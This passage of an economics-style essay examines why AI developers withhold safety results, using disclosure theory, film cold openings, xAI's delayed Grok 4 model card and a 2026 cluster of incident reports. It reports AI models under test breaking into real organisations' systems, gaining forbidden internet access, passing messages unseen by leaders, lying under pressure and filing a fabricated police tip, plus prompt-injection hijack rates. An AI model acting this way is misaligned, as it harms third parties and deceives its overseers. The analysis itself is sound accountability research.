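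Jin and colleagues then estimated where receivers' beliefs fell between correct and completely naive. A completely naive receiver thinks a blank is equally likely to hide any of the five numbers. Receivers could guess only in half steps, so several degrees of naivety would produce the same guess, and the weight on naive beliefs could be estimated only as a range. That range was 4% to 59% with fixed roles and no feedback, 3% to 56% with changing roles and no feedback, and 0.1% to 14% with feedback. Most individual players' estimates were close to one extreme or the other, so it is probably more accurate to describe some buyers as naive than to describe all of them as partly naive.

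If AI buyers resembled the players with fixed roles and no feedback, the threshold for safety scores would be between 4 and 37. A cruder calculation puts it at about 29, since the average guess of 2.24 lies 40% of the way from the true average of 1.73 to the naive guess of 3. That is probably too high, because confusion also raised the guesses. So if buyers were this naive, a quarter of developers might stay silent, but not most of them unless most scores were low.

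Cohen and Li (2022) propose a version of cursed equilibrium in which people draw conclusions from events they observe but neglect what they could learn from hypothetical ones. On that view, buyers might interpret silence better if somebody pointed it out. The receivers in the experiment saw a blank and still guessed too high, so pointing out the silence may not be enough. But a customer who never notices that a system card is missing is even less likely to draw the right conclusion.

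### Feedback works, but statistics may not

Receivers' guesses improved a lot when they learned the hidden number after each round. They overestimated hidden numbers by an average of 0.30 in the first 15 rounds with feedback and only 0.03 in the last 15. Receivers who learned that they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time a sender reported nothing. Senders adjusted too, and in the last five rounds they reported every 3 and two thirds of the 2s.

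Without feedback, receivers with fixed roles learned almost nothing. Their average error rose from 0.51 in the first 15 rounds to 0.59 in the last 15, because they lowered their guesses only a little while the numbers senders were hiding fell even faster. Taking turns as a sender didn't help much. The average error of players who switched roles fell from 0.58 to 0.42, but over the whole game it was nearly as large as for players with fixed roles. This matters for AI because many companies buy a model from one developer and sell a product built on it to somebody else. Keeping quiet about their own product's weaknesses may not make them much more suspicious of a supplier that does the same.

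Jin and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy by showing players how many times senders had reported and withheld each number, then having them play five more rounds. In a VoxEU article about an early version of the study, they wrote that this improved receivers' guesses and led senders to disclose more. In their revised paper, based on the Harvard sessions, they found no significant effect, and the average guess after a blank even rose slightly.

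The revised result weakens the case that counts of published safety results will make buyers more skeptical. SemiAnalysis could tell buyers that Chinese developers had published results for 3.6% of their models. Jin and colleagues told their players much more, including exactly which numbers senders tended to hide, and the players still didn't become more skeptical.

Earlier experiments had come closer to full unraveling. According to Jin and colleagues, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) ran auctions for items whose quality the seller could disclose or conceal, and found that the prices and quality of the undisclosed items unraveled. An experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) also came close to the theory's prediction. Later experiments have included sellers who may have no information to disclose, which may also be true of some Chinese developers.

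The unraveling in the 1989 auctions is surprising because, if a few bidders are naive, they should win and keep the price of undisclosed items high. Economists disagree about how to interpret the data. Eyster and Rabin say the data support cursed equilibrium, which predicts that even sellers with fairly good news may conceal it. This reading and the unraveling one could both be right if prices fell a long way without reaching the bottom.

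People may also struggle to apply what they learn in one setting to another. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018), which changed how many secret numbers were possible and found that players had trouble applying what they had learned from one set to another. A business that has learned to be suspicious of a missing jailbreak score might be less suspicious of a missing hacking score.

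### Films that critics didn't see

The film business offers a test outside the laboratory. Studios normally show a film to critics well before its release, but sometimes they make critics wait until it opens, a practice called cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) ask in *To Review or Not to Review?* whether moviegoers realize that a film that opens without reviews is probably bad.

An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* points out that neither Dye's explanation nor Verrecchia's fits the film business well. Screenings for critics cost thousands of dollars to arrange, while the median film in the draft's sample cost $35 million to make. Studios also know how good their films are, because they nearly always show them to test audiences first. If studios can still profit by hiding bad films, the most likely reason is that some moviegoers are naive. The head of one film company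 told the researchers that critics can only put people off seeing a bad film.

*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios released roughly a tenth of them without showing them to critics first. Critics eventually gave those films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67.

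The researchers compared films that opened cold, meaning without advance screenings for critics, with other films. Cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% higher revenue in the United States, after allowing for differences in critics' and audiences' ratings, production budget, advertising, number of cinemas, stars, genre and other factors. If moviegoers interpreted silence correctly, a cold opening should have made no difference to revenue.

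Moviegoers were also disappointed, as the theory of naive buyers predicts. On IMDb, they rated cold-opened films about half a point lower out of ten than films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance. Cold opening raised revenue less in Mexico, where films usually open later and American reviews are already available.

### Could something else explain the extra revenue?

The early draft, which covers fewer films, considers several other explanations. The extra revenue was about the same when the researchers measured quality by audience ratings instead of critics' scores. This is evidence against the idea that critics punished studios with unfairly low scores, which would make cold-opened films seem to earn too much for their quality. Audiences and critics also agreed about as closely on horror films and comedies, which account for most cold openings, as on other genres, which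 makes it less likely that fans of those two genres simply don't care what critics think.

Audiences were more disappointed by bad films that opened cold than by bad films that critics had seen first. This counts against another possible explanation, that many people never look at reviews and don't know which films lack them. Such people would overestimate bad films whether or not critics had seen them, so they would be equally disappointed by both kinds, and studios would gain nothing extra from a cold opening.

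An unmeasured quality of the films, such as a brilliant trailer for a terrible film, is harder to rule out. A studio with such a trailer should spend heavily on showing it. But in the 2013 paper, cold-opened films with unusually large advertising budgets did worse than other cold-opened films, and the executives the researchers interviewed didn't suggest any other hidden factor.

Studios also choose which films to open cold, and presumably pick the ones that will benefit. When Brown and colleagues compared cold-opened films only with films that had seemed similarly likely to open cold, the difference in revenue grew to between 35% and 55%. This makes it less likely that the studios' choice of films alone explains the difference, but Brown and colleagues warn that they haven't proved that cold openings raise revenue.

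The biggest weakness is that nearly all of the effect comes from the second half of the decade. From 2000 to 2005, studios opened about 6% of films cold, and the small difference in revenue could have been due to chance. From 2006 to 2009, the share rose to about 18%, and the difference was much larger.

Brown and colleagues also estimated how good moviegoers expected a cold-opened film to be, on a scale where the average film scores 50. They used a model in which people follow the unraveling argument for only a few steps. People who take no steps expect 50, those who take one step expect 25, and those who take more expect less. The estimated expectation was 25 in the earlier period, when cold-opened films actually averaged 13, and 50 in the later period, when they averaged 24. By the formula for naive buyers, about a third of moviegoers were naive in the earlier period and all of them were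 in the later one.

These figures are best taken as rough, because it seems unlikely that the public lost the ability to interpret a missing review in the middle of the decade. Brown and colleagues suggest, in what they call speculation, that audiences fail to learn because new moviegoers keep arriving who have not yet seen many cold-opened films. People aged 12 to 24 buy a third of all cinema tickets. If the researchers are right, a market that keeps attracting new customers, as AI does, could continue to have many naive buyers for a long time.

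The studios may have been too cautious. If moviegoers expected a cold-opened film to be average, studios could have hidden every below-average film, or half of all films. Even in the later period, they hid fewer than one in five. Brown and colleagues think studios were still discovering how naive their customers were, though the studios learned faster than the customers did. AI developers may be at a similar stage, so the formula gives the amount of silence naive buyers would allow, which may be more than we should expect to see.

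A studio can also gain a lot by delaying a bad film's reviews for just a few days. In *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?*, Follows reports that films tend to be worse when their reviews come out closer to release, and cites research in which bad reviews did most of their damage in the first week. AI models stay on sale for months, so a developer would gain less from a delay of the same length. However, Google went 34 days without publishing results on Gemini 2.5 Pro's dangerous capabilities, and those days covered the period when the model attracted the most attention.

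### Salad dressing and spotless restaurants

Sellers in other markets are also reluctant to disclose, though not always for the same reason. Jin and colleagues cite Mathios (2000) on salad dressing as an example of incomplete disclosure, and note that many foods carried no nutritional information until the law required it. A label costs little, and a manufacturer can easily find out how much fat its dressing contains. Shoppers can't taste how much fat they are eating, so they learn little about an unlabeled dressing's fat content by eating it.

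Restaurants are more puzzling. The American Economic Association describes a 2018 study that found many restaurants with the top hygiene grade, A+, don't display it. Customers' naivety can't explain this, because a restaurant with an above-average grade should gain by posting it even if every customer is naive.

The study's title refers to "countersignaling", the idea that the best sellers don't need to show off because people already have other evidence that they are good. If AI developers behaved like these restaurants, the ones with the best reputation for safety would publish the least. But DeepSeek and Mistral, which published nothing on weapons or hacking, also did badly on public safety benchmarks, so countersignaling doesn't seem to explain much of the silence in AI.

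### How much feedback do AI buyers get?

Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work best for qualities that customers can judge immediately in products they buy often, such as the crunchiness of breakfast cereal. They expect it to work less well for qualities that customers can't easily check even after buying, such as the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. AI safety includes qualities of both kinds.

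A business that uses an AI model to answer customers' questions will soon find out if the model is rude or refuses reasonable requests. It will learn that the model is easy to jailbreak when somebody tricks it into saying something embarrassing, which might take months. The business can also run its own jailbreak test, which comes closest to the feedback in the experiment. Few small customers will do that, and new customers will choose their first model without any experience.

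Buyers learn very little from experience when accidents are rare. Suppose a silent developer's model has either a 1% or a 3% chance each year of causing a serious accident, and a buyer thinks the two are equally likely. If a year passes without an accident, she should lower the chance that she has the riskier model from 50% to 49.5%. After ten such years, the chance would still be 45%, and she would have replaced the model long before then.

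Buyers may learn nothing about some dangers. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the developer's other customers are unlikely to find out which model it was, and they won't see the virology score that the developer withheld. In the experiment, only the group with feedback learned the undisclosed numbers. Buyers of AI models are usually in the same position as the other two groups, which didn't get that feedback.

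The feedback is therefore worst for weapons and hacking, the risks that many developers say least about. A buyer who is naive about these risks will probably stay naive, but she may also have little reason to care, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Neither study can show how a buyer with little reason to care behaves, because the experiment paid every receiver to guess accurately and moviegoers want to see good films. The customers who bought xAI's Grok 4 might have been naive, or they might not have minded.

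## xAI's Grok 4: buyers who were misled, or buyers who did not mind

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes a livestream in which Musk and xAI researchers showed the model solving an advanced maths problem and predicting the winner of baseball's World Series. The company claimed top benchmark scores but published no system card. That same week, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had apologised.

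Some people noticed the missing card immediately. The software developer Willison (2025) mentioned it in a post arguing that xAI must do much better if it wants developers to build on Grok. Futurism reports that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even DeepSeek as companies that usually publish such cards. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic calling the omission "reckless". Marks wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

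Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that xAI had done no safety testing. He said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. When Nolan asked xAI whether a card existed or would be published, the company did not reply.

In theory, Hendrycks's statement should have made xAI's silence look worse, because anyone who believed him could no longer attribute it to a lack of testing.

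### What customers learned in August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. To measure dangerous capabilities, xAI removed the model's safeguards. The version for businesses scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and the consumer version scored 71%. Human experts had scored 22.1%. On a test of finding mistakes in biology protocols, the business version scored 47%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology the area of highest concern. It did not test for radiological or nuclear weapons, and it reported that Grok 4 was still worse at hacking than a human professional.

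Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions in a test that pressures models to lie. But with its safeguards on, it answered almost no harmful requests, and at most 1% of them when xAI's testers used jailbreaks. xAI concluded that the model posed a low risk overall.

The refusal results don't show how Grok 4 behaved in July. xAI tested the versions that customers were using when it wrote the card, and it credited much of their good behavior to instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It did not say when it added those instructions. Perhaps xAI waited to publish until it had better refusal rates. The biology scores are more informative about July, because xAI measured them without safeguards. A skeptical customer who guessed that Grok 4 had a dangerous amount of virology knowledge would have been right.

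### What the government deals can show

The US Defense Department reached an agreement with xAI in July 2025, the month Grok 4 launched. Negotiations had probably begun before anyone could notice that Grok 4 had no model card, so the timing is little evidence of how the department interpreted the missing card.

The main civilian deal came on 25 September, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, made Grok available to all of them. According to GSA (2025), each agency could have Grok 4 and the cheaper Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. The announcement included praise for the models' abilities but no mention of safety results.

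xAI had already published model cards by the time of the deal, so the deal doesn't clearly show that a large customer was willing to buy without them. The Grok 4 card was five weeks old, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated six days before the deal. OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), but both companies' prices were nominal, and a difference of about a dollar can't be read as a discount for poor safety. The offer was open to every agency, which doesn't show how many accepted it.

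The government had also run its own tests. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* cites a Wired report that an earlier deal had collapsed after Grok's antisemitic posts. GSA's AI safety team then examined Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the problem and find its cause, and looked for systematic bias. The agency's data office used the findings to decide that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines.

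xAI apparently lost business for a while over safety, but because of what Grok had said in public rather than what the company had left unpublished. More than 30 advocacy groups later objected to the government's use of Grok because of ideological bias, and FedScoop describes no objection to the missing virology scores. An agency that gives its staff an antisemitic chatbot will be embarrassed by it, but its purchase makes no difference to whether a stranger uses the same model to plan a biological attack.

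### Microsoft's warning label

Microsoft sold Grok 4 to businesses through its cloud service, Azure, after running its own safety tests. It told customers on its product page, *Grok 4* (2025), that the model was "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered through Azure. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft advised customers to add safety instructions and a content filter, and to test the model themselves before using it in a product.

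This seems to conflict with xAI's report that Grok 4 gave almost no harmful answers. Both could be accurate, because xAI tested Grok 4 with its own instructions and filters, while Microsoft's advice suggests that Azure customers had to supply some of their own.

Anyone who read that page and still chose Grok 4 was not misled by a lack of disclosure. Some customers will have added the filter and reasonably considered the problem solved. Others may have used the model for something where harmful answers hardly mattered. Microsoft is harder to call naive or uninformed, because it had evidence that the model was worse than its alternatives, published a summary, and kept selling it.

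### Why did people buy it?

Many of the people who subscribed to Grok in July 2025 had probably never heard of a system card, so they would have inferred nothing from the lack of one. That would make them naive in the sense used for moviegoers and laboratory subjects. But nobody seems to have asked them what they thought Grok's test scores were, and we can't infer it from their decision to subscribe.

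Other buyers may have suspected that the results were bad and bought Grok anyway. A company that uses an AI model to summarise contracts wants accurate summaries. If the model also refuses to help terrorists, that benefits other people but does almost nothing for the company, which would never make such a request.

A third group, which included GSA and Microsoft, could test Grok 4 themselves, so they had less need of xAI's card, at least for the kinds of harm they tested. But a small business might assume that Grok 4 is safe enough because Microsoft sells it, and so miss the point of Microsoft's warning.

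It is also possible that xAI showed its results privately to customers who asked. Unraveling could then happen in private. A large customer would ask for the virology score, a developer with a reasonable score would show it, and the customer would infer from a refusal that the score was unfavorable. Hendrycks knew about the tests, so the information wasn't confined to xAI's staff, but there is no public evidence that customers saw the scores before August.

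Sales figures from just before and after 20 August, when the model card came out, would help separate these groups. Suppose the card showed that Grok 4 deserved a safety score of 30. Naive buyers, who had assumed 50, would want it less, while skeptical buyers, who had assumed 10, would want it more. Demand wouldn't change among buyers who had already seen the scores or didn't care about them. The comparison would work only if xAI hadn't changed its prices or improved the model at the same time.

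Public complaints are weaker evidence of what buyers do than sales figures. Osmani, a software developer writing about the later Grok 4.5, mentions users who won't adopt it because of governance concerns tied to its ownership. He wanted the company to publish more about its safeguards and governance, which he thought would give people more reason to use Grok. But users who object to the owner might stay away however good the safety results were.

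### How indifference keeps developers silent

An indifferent buyer can correctly infer what a developer's silence implies about safety, but pays only a fraction, *w*, for each point of it. The threshold for publishing is then 2*c*/*w*, as with Google's report.

With a publishing cost of 2 and *w* at 0.05, that threshold is 80. A developer with a score of 79 could raise its income by only 1.95 by publishing, because its score is 39 points above the average of 40 for silent developers and each point is worth 0.05. That is slightly less than the cost, so the developer has no reason to publish, even though its result is very good and its customers know how to interpret silence.

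*w* can be read as the buyer's share of the harm. If an unsafe model does 95% of its damage to people who didn't buy it, a selfish buyer will pay to avoid only the remaining 5%. The share varies with the risk. A government agency might count antisemitic answers in full and ignore help with virology. The same cost of 2 would then give a threshold of 4 for results on antisemitism and far above 80 for results on virology.

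Indifference keeps developers silent only when publishing has a cost, while naivety can do so even when it is free. When both are present, and a share *n* of buyers are naive, the threshold becomes

*t* = (100*n* + 2*c*/*w*)/(1 + *n*)

With a cost of 2, this gives:

| Buyers | Threshold if safety counts in full (*w* = 1) | Threshold if it counts for a twentieth (*w* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| All skeptical | 4 | 80 |
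| Half naive | 36 | 86.7 |
| All naive | 52 | 90 |

Teaching buyers what silence means can reduce the threshold from 52 to 4 in the first column, but only from 90 to 80 in the second. A campaign to explain system cards to Grok's customers might therefore succeed in informing them and still leave most developers silent.

The two kinds of buyer are also hard to tell apart by what they pay. At *w* = 0.05, models with no published results have an average score of 40, while a naive buyer assumes 50, a difference worth half a point of price. When most buyers are indifferent, the few who do care can learn little from a developer's silence, because a good developer may be just as quiet as a bad one. Those customers have to run their own tests.

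Those tests can make it more attractive for a developer not to publish its results. Suppose a fifth of a developer's sales go to buyers who give safety full weight, and the rest go to buyers who ignore it. The average *w* is then 0.2, and a cost of 2 gives a threshold of 20. If three quarters of the careful buyers start testing models themselves, or see the results in private, a published score no longer affects what they pay. Only a twentieth of sales now depend on it, and the threshold rises to 80. GSA and Microsoft may have protected themselves this way while weakening the pressure on xAI to inform everyone else.

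### What would make an indifferent customer's supplier publish?

A plain notice that a developer has published no safety results might help a naive buyer, although the laboratory evidence suggests that people learn more from experience than from statistics. An indifferent buyer would accept the notice as true and buy the model anyway.

Making buyers pay for the harm they cause would increase *w* for some risks. If a company is liable when its customer-service chatbot gives dangerous advice, it has a reason to compare models before choosing one. Buyer liability would work badly for biological weapons, because a company that uses Grok for contracts plays no part in a terrorist's use of it. Holding xAI liable would give it a reason to make the model safer, but wouldn't make its customers more interested in the test results.

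Large buyers have a simpler remedy. They can refuse to buy a model without a published card. If a developer that doesn't publish loses contracts worth *L* as a result, the threshold falls to 2(*c* − *L*)/*w*. Once *L* is as large as *c*, every developer publishes, however little its other customers care. With a publishing cost of 2, a single buyer whose business is worth 2 would be enough. The US government could probably be that buyer for a company like xAI.

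GSA's chief AI officer told FedScoop that the agency had created a process for approving "families" of models and a safety team to evaluate them for different tasks, partly by trying to make them misbehave. But a process like this informs only the agency. Requiring developers to publish safety results would also inform the public. The requirement would have to name the tests, because otherwise a developer could satisfy it with a model card full of refusal rates and leave out the virology score, which matters most to people who aren't customers.

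### More cards, written for customers

xAI has published much more since Grok 4. It now operates as SpaceXAI, after becoming part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and its *Trust & Safety* page promises detailed cards for every frontier model. The delays have become shorter too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and the model's card is dated six days later. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both carry the date 12 August, though the company corrected several of the safety results five days afterwards.

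xAI may have made the change more because of the law than because of customers. In its December 2025 safety framework, xAI (2025) stated that it was complying with California's new transparency law.

xAI's cards report bad results as well as good ones. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) shows that under pressure the model lied on 27% of questions, down from 43% for Grok 4. It also shows that when its instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, twice Grok 4's rate. For two other tests, xAI gave the new scores without the old ones, which are in the earlier card. The share of malicious tasks the model carried out rose from 14% to 30%, and the success rate of attempts to hijack it with hidden instructions rose from 2% to 33%. xAI may have changed how it ran these tests, but the comparison is important to any customer who plans to let Grok read outside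 documents.

Although xAI had published more documents, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers lowered its grade from a D in December 2025 to an F in July 2026. They complained that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and that its procedures did not connect a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release. xAI completed the Institute's questionnaire for the earlier report but not for the later one.

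A week or two later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) did include a test of AI research, with 29 tasks such as debugging the systems used to train new models. The company presented the result as a strength, and said the card was mainly meant to detail the model's capabilities and show where Grok was most useful. On a hacking test, it reported 80.4% for Grok 4.5 with its usual safeguards off, and 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had refused to do the tasks. A customer who wants to find flaws in its own software would prefer the higher score, though a safety researcher might prefer the 0%.

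If customers dislike refusals enough, *w* could be negative for some results, so that a developer gains by showing how little its model refuses. SpaceXAI has tried to appeal to both kinds of customer. The biotechnology company LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 on a benchmark that rewards a model both for refusing disguised dangerous requests and for helping with legitimate research. A version available after the launch scored higher than any other model LatchBio had tested, and much higher than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI publicised the result and argued that refusing routine biological work is as serious a risk as helping a malicious user.

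By September, safety results were part of the sales pitch for Grok. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company claimed record scores for Grok 4.7 on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, the company's own test of how models handle hacking requests. Both benchmarks penalise a model for refusing legitimate work, so even customers who don't care about terrorism have a reason to want a high score. Most customers had no such reason to care about the virology score that xAI held back for six weeks in 2025.

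## The incident reports of July 2026: how one developer's disclosure changes the meaning of others' silence

The disclosure models described so far treat each developer separately, but customers compare companies, so one developer's bad news may change what they infer from another's silence. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three other organisations' systems. More reports followed until October.

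These reports contain information similar to that in system cards, because most of the incidents happened while the companies were training or testing models. Silence here means that a developer has told the public nothing about such incidents.

### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, though Willison notes that it did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate unusual activity, and the next day they found credentials that matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

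That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. In August, while assembling records for METR to review, it noticed that the search had missed some runs, and it found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that incident and described a much wider search, of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

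All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that also worked with Anthropic's rivals. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July about breaches during its tests, and that it considered the breaches a single issue. The four companies told the public separately, and Google was last.

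OpenAI also kept quiet about an incident on DseWiki, a German-language coding site where its agents had made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, researchers documented the edits and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about them for weeks.

OpenAI then began to publish incidents in batches. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the batch of 16 September, and *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Global News, 2026) covers a disclosure nine days later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October. Most of these had happened in May or June.

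Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers cases that the company considers much less severe. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one of them, in which Claude sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Claude claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, and left the form's name and contact fields blank.

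| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September |
| Google and Meta, in Irregular's tests | Before late July | Late July | Separately, with Google last |
| OpenAI, German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before Reuters reported it | When Reuters reported it |
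| OpenAI, latest four | June | August or September for three of them | Mid-October |

### Two silences that looked the same

On 22 July, Anthropic had not publicly reported any break-ins because, by its own account, it didn't know of any. By 28 July it had known about three for four days and still had not reported them publicly. An outsider could not have told on either date whether Anthropic knew of any break-ins, which is the uncertainty that Dye's model describes.

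Until 24 July, then, Anthropic was uninformed in Dye's sense. Unlike Dye's managers, who wait for news to arrive, it had held the evidence in its own records for months. In four of the test runs, the model had written in its reasoning that the company it was attacking was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the developer generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished. It could have checked the rest at any time, just as OpenAI could have run any safety test it liked on GPT-4.1.

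Anthropic may have failed to look earlier simply because nobody there had thought its hacking tests could reach the internet. Nothing suggests that it avoided looking so that it would have nothing to disclose. Once it had a reason to search, it found the three incidents in only a day, and it stopped the tests on the first day.

OpenAI's position before July is harder to classify. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May. A security alert followed in June, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled a further alert on 5 July did not realize that agents had been passing messages to one another, and hacking tests resumed two days later. In Dye's model, a manager either has the news or doesn't, but in a large company an employee may have it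 while the people who decide what to publish don't. OpenAI's leaders might honestly have told a customer in June that they knew of no such incidents.

Google and Meta are easier to classify because, if Irregular's account is right, both companies knew from late July. Any silence after that was then deliberate, whatever the reason.

### How bad news about one company draws out others

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study how firms that may be withholding news respond to public news. As in Dye's model, investors don't know whether a firm has learned anything. In this model they also don't know when, so a firm may wait before disclosing. The paper shows that bad news about the market can make firms disclose immediately, while good news slows disclosure, so announcements of bad news come in clusters.

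Companies' earnings warnings follow this pattern. In a summary of *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya notes that these warnings cluster within an industry and that good news does not. Some clustering is expected because firms in an industry have similar fortunes, but the timing suggests that the firms also respond to one another.

The model with scores from 0 to 100 shows how this could work. Suppose the score measures how well a developer has kept its models under control, and half of developers know their score. As before, buyers rate a silent developer at 41.4, and developers that know they scored higher have already published. Then a disaster at one company convinces buyers that scores run only from 0 to 80. Buyers now rate a silent developer at 33.1, so developers that know they scored between 33.1 and 41.4 publish immediately. These scores are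 all well below 50, which buyers had thought was the average, so the public sees a run of bad news.

Suppose instead that good news convinces buyers that scores run from 20 to 100. Buyers would then expect a silent developer's model to score about 54. Every developer still hiding a score has one below 41.4, so none of them publishes.

Acharya and colleagues find it surprising that bad news has this effect only if firms could have disclosed before it arrived. The example suggests why. If developers could not publish until after the disaster, buyers would judge them on a scale from 0 to 80, and 59% of those with a score would publish, the same share as on the original scale. But developers with better scores have already published, so the disaster leads those with the next-best scores to publish.

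The example leaves out one reason to wait. A developer that expects news about the industry can hold its own result until the news arrives, then publish if the news is bad and stay silent if it is good.

### When the news makes rivals search their records

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's theory is about firms that already have something to release. In the 2009 version of their paper, they assume that a firm learns its own news at a random time, unrelated to the state of the economy. Anthropic, however, learned about its incidents because of OpenAI's announcement.

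A rival's announcement can therefore affect *p*, the chance that a developer has something to disclose. Suppose that before 21 July, buyers thought only one developer in ten knew how its models had behaved in such tests. Silence would have been worth 48.7. If buyers came to believe that nine in ten knew, silence would be worth only 24. A developer with a score of 35 would stay silent in the first case and publish in the second, even if buyers' opinion of the industry's average safety hadn't changed.

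The announcement also gives developers more reason to search, since they can still keep quiet about a bad score. Searching raises a developer's average income by 13.2 when silence is worth 48.7, and by 28.9 when silence is worth 24. The gain is larger in the second case because buyers now suspect a developer that hasn't searched of hiding something. One company's report can thus lead rivals to search and buyers to expect that they have searched, which further lowers the value of silence for the rest. Anthropic may have added to the pressure by encouraging other developers to carry out similar reviews.

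The shared supplier is a simpler explanation for part of the cluster. Irregular considered the breaches at the four companies a single issue and informed them all at about the same time. All four would probably have reported the breaches even if none had thought about what others would infer from its silence.

Irregular's involvement should also have made it harder to stay silent, because each company knew that at least one outsider had the same information. Yet the disclosures were spread over seven weeks. Acharya and colleagues' theory predicts a quick response to bad news, so it fits Anthropic's six days much better than Google's delay. Google may have needed time to investigate or to warn the organisations affected, which would be a cost of disclosing early.

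### Were the reports better than silence?

These unflattering reports can still fit the theory, because in Dye's model a developer publishes a bad result if silence would make buyers assume something worse.

Anthropic's July report passes this test fairly well. After OpenAI's announcement, a suspicious reader might have imagined that other companies' models were escaping too. Anthropic could answer that it had found problems in only six of 141,006 test runs. It also listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. For example, its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake instead of breaking out, and the newest of the three had stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

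In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence. After more analysis, it concluded that its models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation and had acted recklessly. It also said its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong. A company that disclosed problems only when silence would look worse would have had little reason to volunteer this correction, though METR was about to examine the same records and might have reached the same conclusion.

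Comparing OpenAI's first announcement with ordinary silence is misleading, because OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its involvement secret for long. The company called the incident "unprecedented", and it's hard to imagine that customers had assumed anything worse. But Hugging Face, the victim, was already investigating, and on 20 July it told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had appeared in its evidence. If OpenAI had stayed silent, customers would probably have heard the same news from Hugging Face.

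The wiki incident fits the theory least well. OpenAI explained that it had considered the edits "similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier publications. If so, another report would have told customers little, and even a small disclosure cost could have prevented it. But according to Reuters, OpenAI kept the incident quiet while it was under pressure over Hugging Face. By then customers had good reason to suspect more incidents, so the theory predicts that silence should have become less attractive.

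### Lawyers, officials, leaks and trust

Legal risk could have encouraged disclosure as well as delayed it. A company that conceals a break-in from the victim may face much worse trouble if the victim finds out later, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to report some serious incidents to the state. The two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so legal caution may help explain why it told them. It doesn't explain as well why Anthropic told the public three days later. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, and the experts it hired worked partly for them. It warns that legal and security obligations can delay publication.

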